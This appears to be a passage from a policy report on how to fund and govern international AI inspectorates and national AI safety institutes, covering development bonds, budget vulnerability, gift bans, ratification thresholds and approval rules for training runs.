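Another option, AI development bonds, would copy an arrangement used to fund vaccines. Governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells investors bonds backed by these pledges. The vaccine programme gets the money immediately, and the governments' later payments repay the bondholders. The arrangement nearly doubled the programme's funds in its first five years.

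The Secretary-General proposes these bonds for computing centres and training, but they would also protect inspectors against retaliation. If a government promised an inspectorate $20 million a year for ten years, investors would pay about $162 million for that promise today at 4 per cent interest. If the inspectors criticised the government in the third year, it could stop paying only by defaulting on bondholders, who might include its own pension funds. The inspectorate would receive $38 million less than the government eventually paid, in exchange for having the money early. It would also need new promises after ten years, and governments that wanted to keep influence over the inspectors would have little reason to make the first ones.

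The fund could also pay grants in stages as countries reached agreed targets, such as adopting a national AI strategy. Donors like payment by results because it shows them what their money has paid for. However, this approach could tempt governments to write strategies that nobody intends to carry out, though the fund might catch the worst of these through monitoring.

### National institutes without a common budget

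Governments pay for their own AI institutes, and the amounts differ widely, as Curl's British and American figures show. The network that connects the institutes has no assessed contributions and no budget that a hostile member could block, and one member cannot stop another's tests by refusing to pay.

Each national institute is vulnerable to its own government's decisions. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American government turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither government needed another country's consent to change its institute's priorities, and either could have closed its institute through the normal national budget.

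Suppose ten institutes together spend $200 million a year, and one of them spends $120 million of it. If that institute's government leaves the network, the other nine still have their $80 million. They lose the departing institute's test results, its specialists and possibly its access to the laboratories in its country. A treaty body that lost 60% of its income would keep its staff for a while, and it would still have the legal right to enter laboratories in the remaining member states.

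The network also has trouble buying things that all its members need. If a secure collection of test questions costs $10 million, each of the ten institutes would gladly pay $1 million to use it, but each would save its money if the others paid. A treaty body could put the whole sum in its budget and bill its members, whereas the institutes have to negotiate or wait for a rich one to buy the collection and share it.

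Separate national budgets make findings harder to suppress. If the British government pressed its institute to soften a report, Canadian or Japanese testers might still publish a blunt one on the same model. With a single international inspectorate, pressure on its head could suppress the only official report. This advantage depends on access. Several institutes can test a model that is on sale, but a developer may give only one institute, or none, access to an unreleased one.

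### Using a forum's rules for inspectors

Weak funding rules are tolerable for WAICO and the Dialogue because an interruption in their work would do little harm. If WAICO ran out of money in September, governments would lose training courses and some business meetings. The same shortfall at an inspectorate would be more serious, because a dangerous model might stay in use until January.

WAICO's Council can reasonably let a developer pay for a conference if it publishes the terms. If an inspectorate approved gifts case by case in the same way, governments would vote on whether a company may give money to the people testing its models, and the company's home government might lobby for the gift. A treaty should exclude such gifts altogether, and sales commissions for the same reason. Paying inspectors according to their findings would also be dangerous, because they would find too many faults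 if paid for each faulty model and too few if paid for each safe one.

Borrowed staff suit a panel that meets a few times a year and reads published research, but they would be a poor basis for inspections, which require steady spending on computers, travel and secure buildings. A department that lent an inspector could also recall that person during an investigation, possibly for ordinary reasons.

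Three ratifications are enough to start a forum, because three governments can usefully meet. Three members could not fund a $200 million inspectorate unless they were very rich, and they would be inspecting only each other. The Paris Agreement on climate change took effect only after 55 parties with 55 per cent of the world's emissions had joined. An AI treaty could take effect once states that together owe a given share of the UN's budget had joined. With a threshold of 50 per cent, no member would initially pay more than twice its UN share. But the six large states that did not sign the September 2026 appeal together owe about 58 per cent, so they could block the treaty by all staying out. With a threshold of 40 per cent, the other states could start without them, initially paying up to two and a half times their UN shares.

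WAICO's voting rule would suit an inspectorate fairly well if it included a deadline for reaching consensus, because a single hostile member could not then block the budget. MIRI's draft would need more changes, even though it is the only one of these designs meant for inspectors. It could let the Director-General's estimate go to the Conference with the Council's recommendation attached, and add a fallback budget and a penalty for arrears.

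They could also require the agency's approval before a training run starts, instead of treating its silence as approval. A budget cut would then delay developers' runs rather than let them through, which would give developers a reason to ask their governments for more reviewers. But developers would also press for deadlines, as the drug industry does with the FDA, and an understaffed agency might still approve runs too easily.
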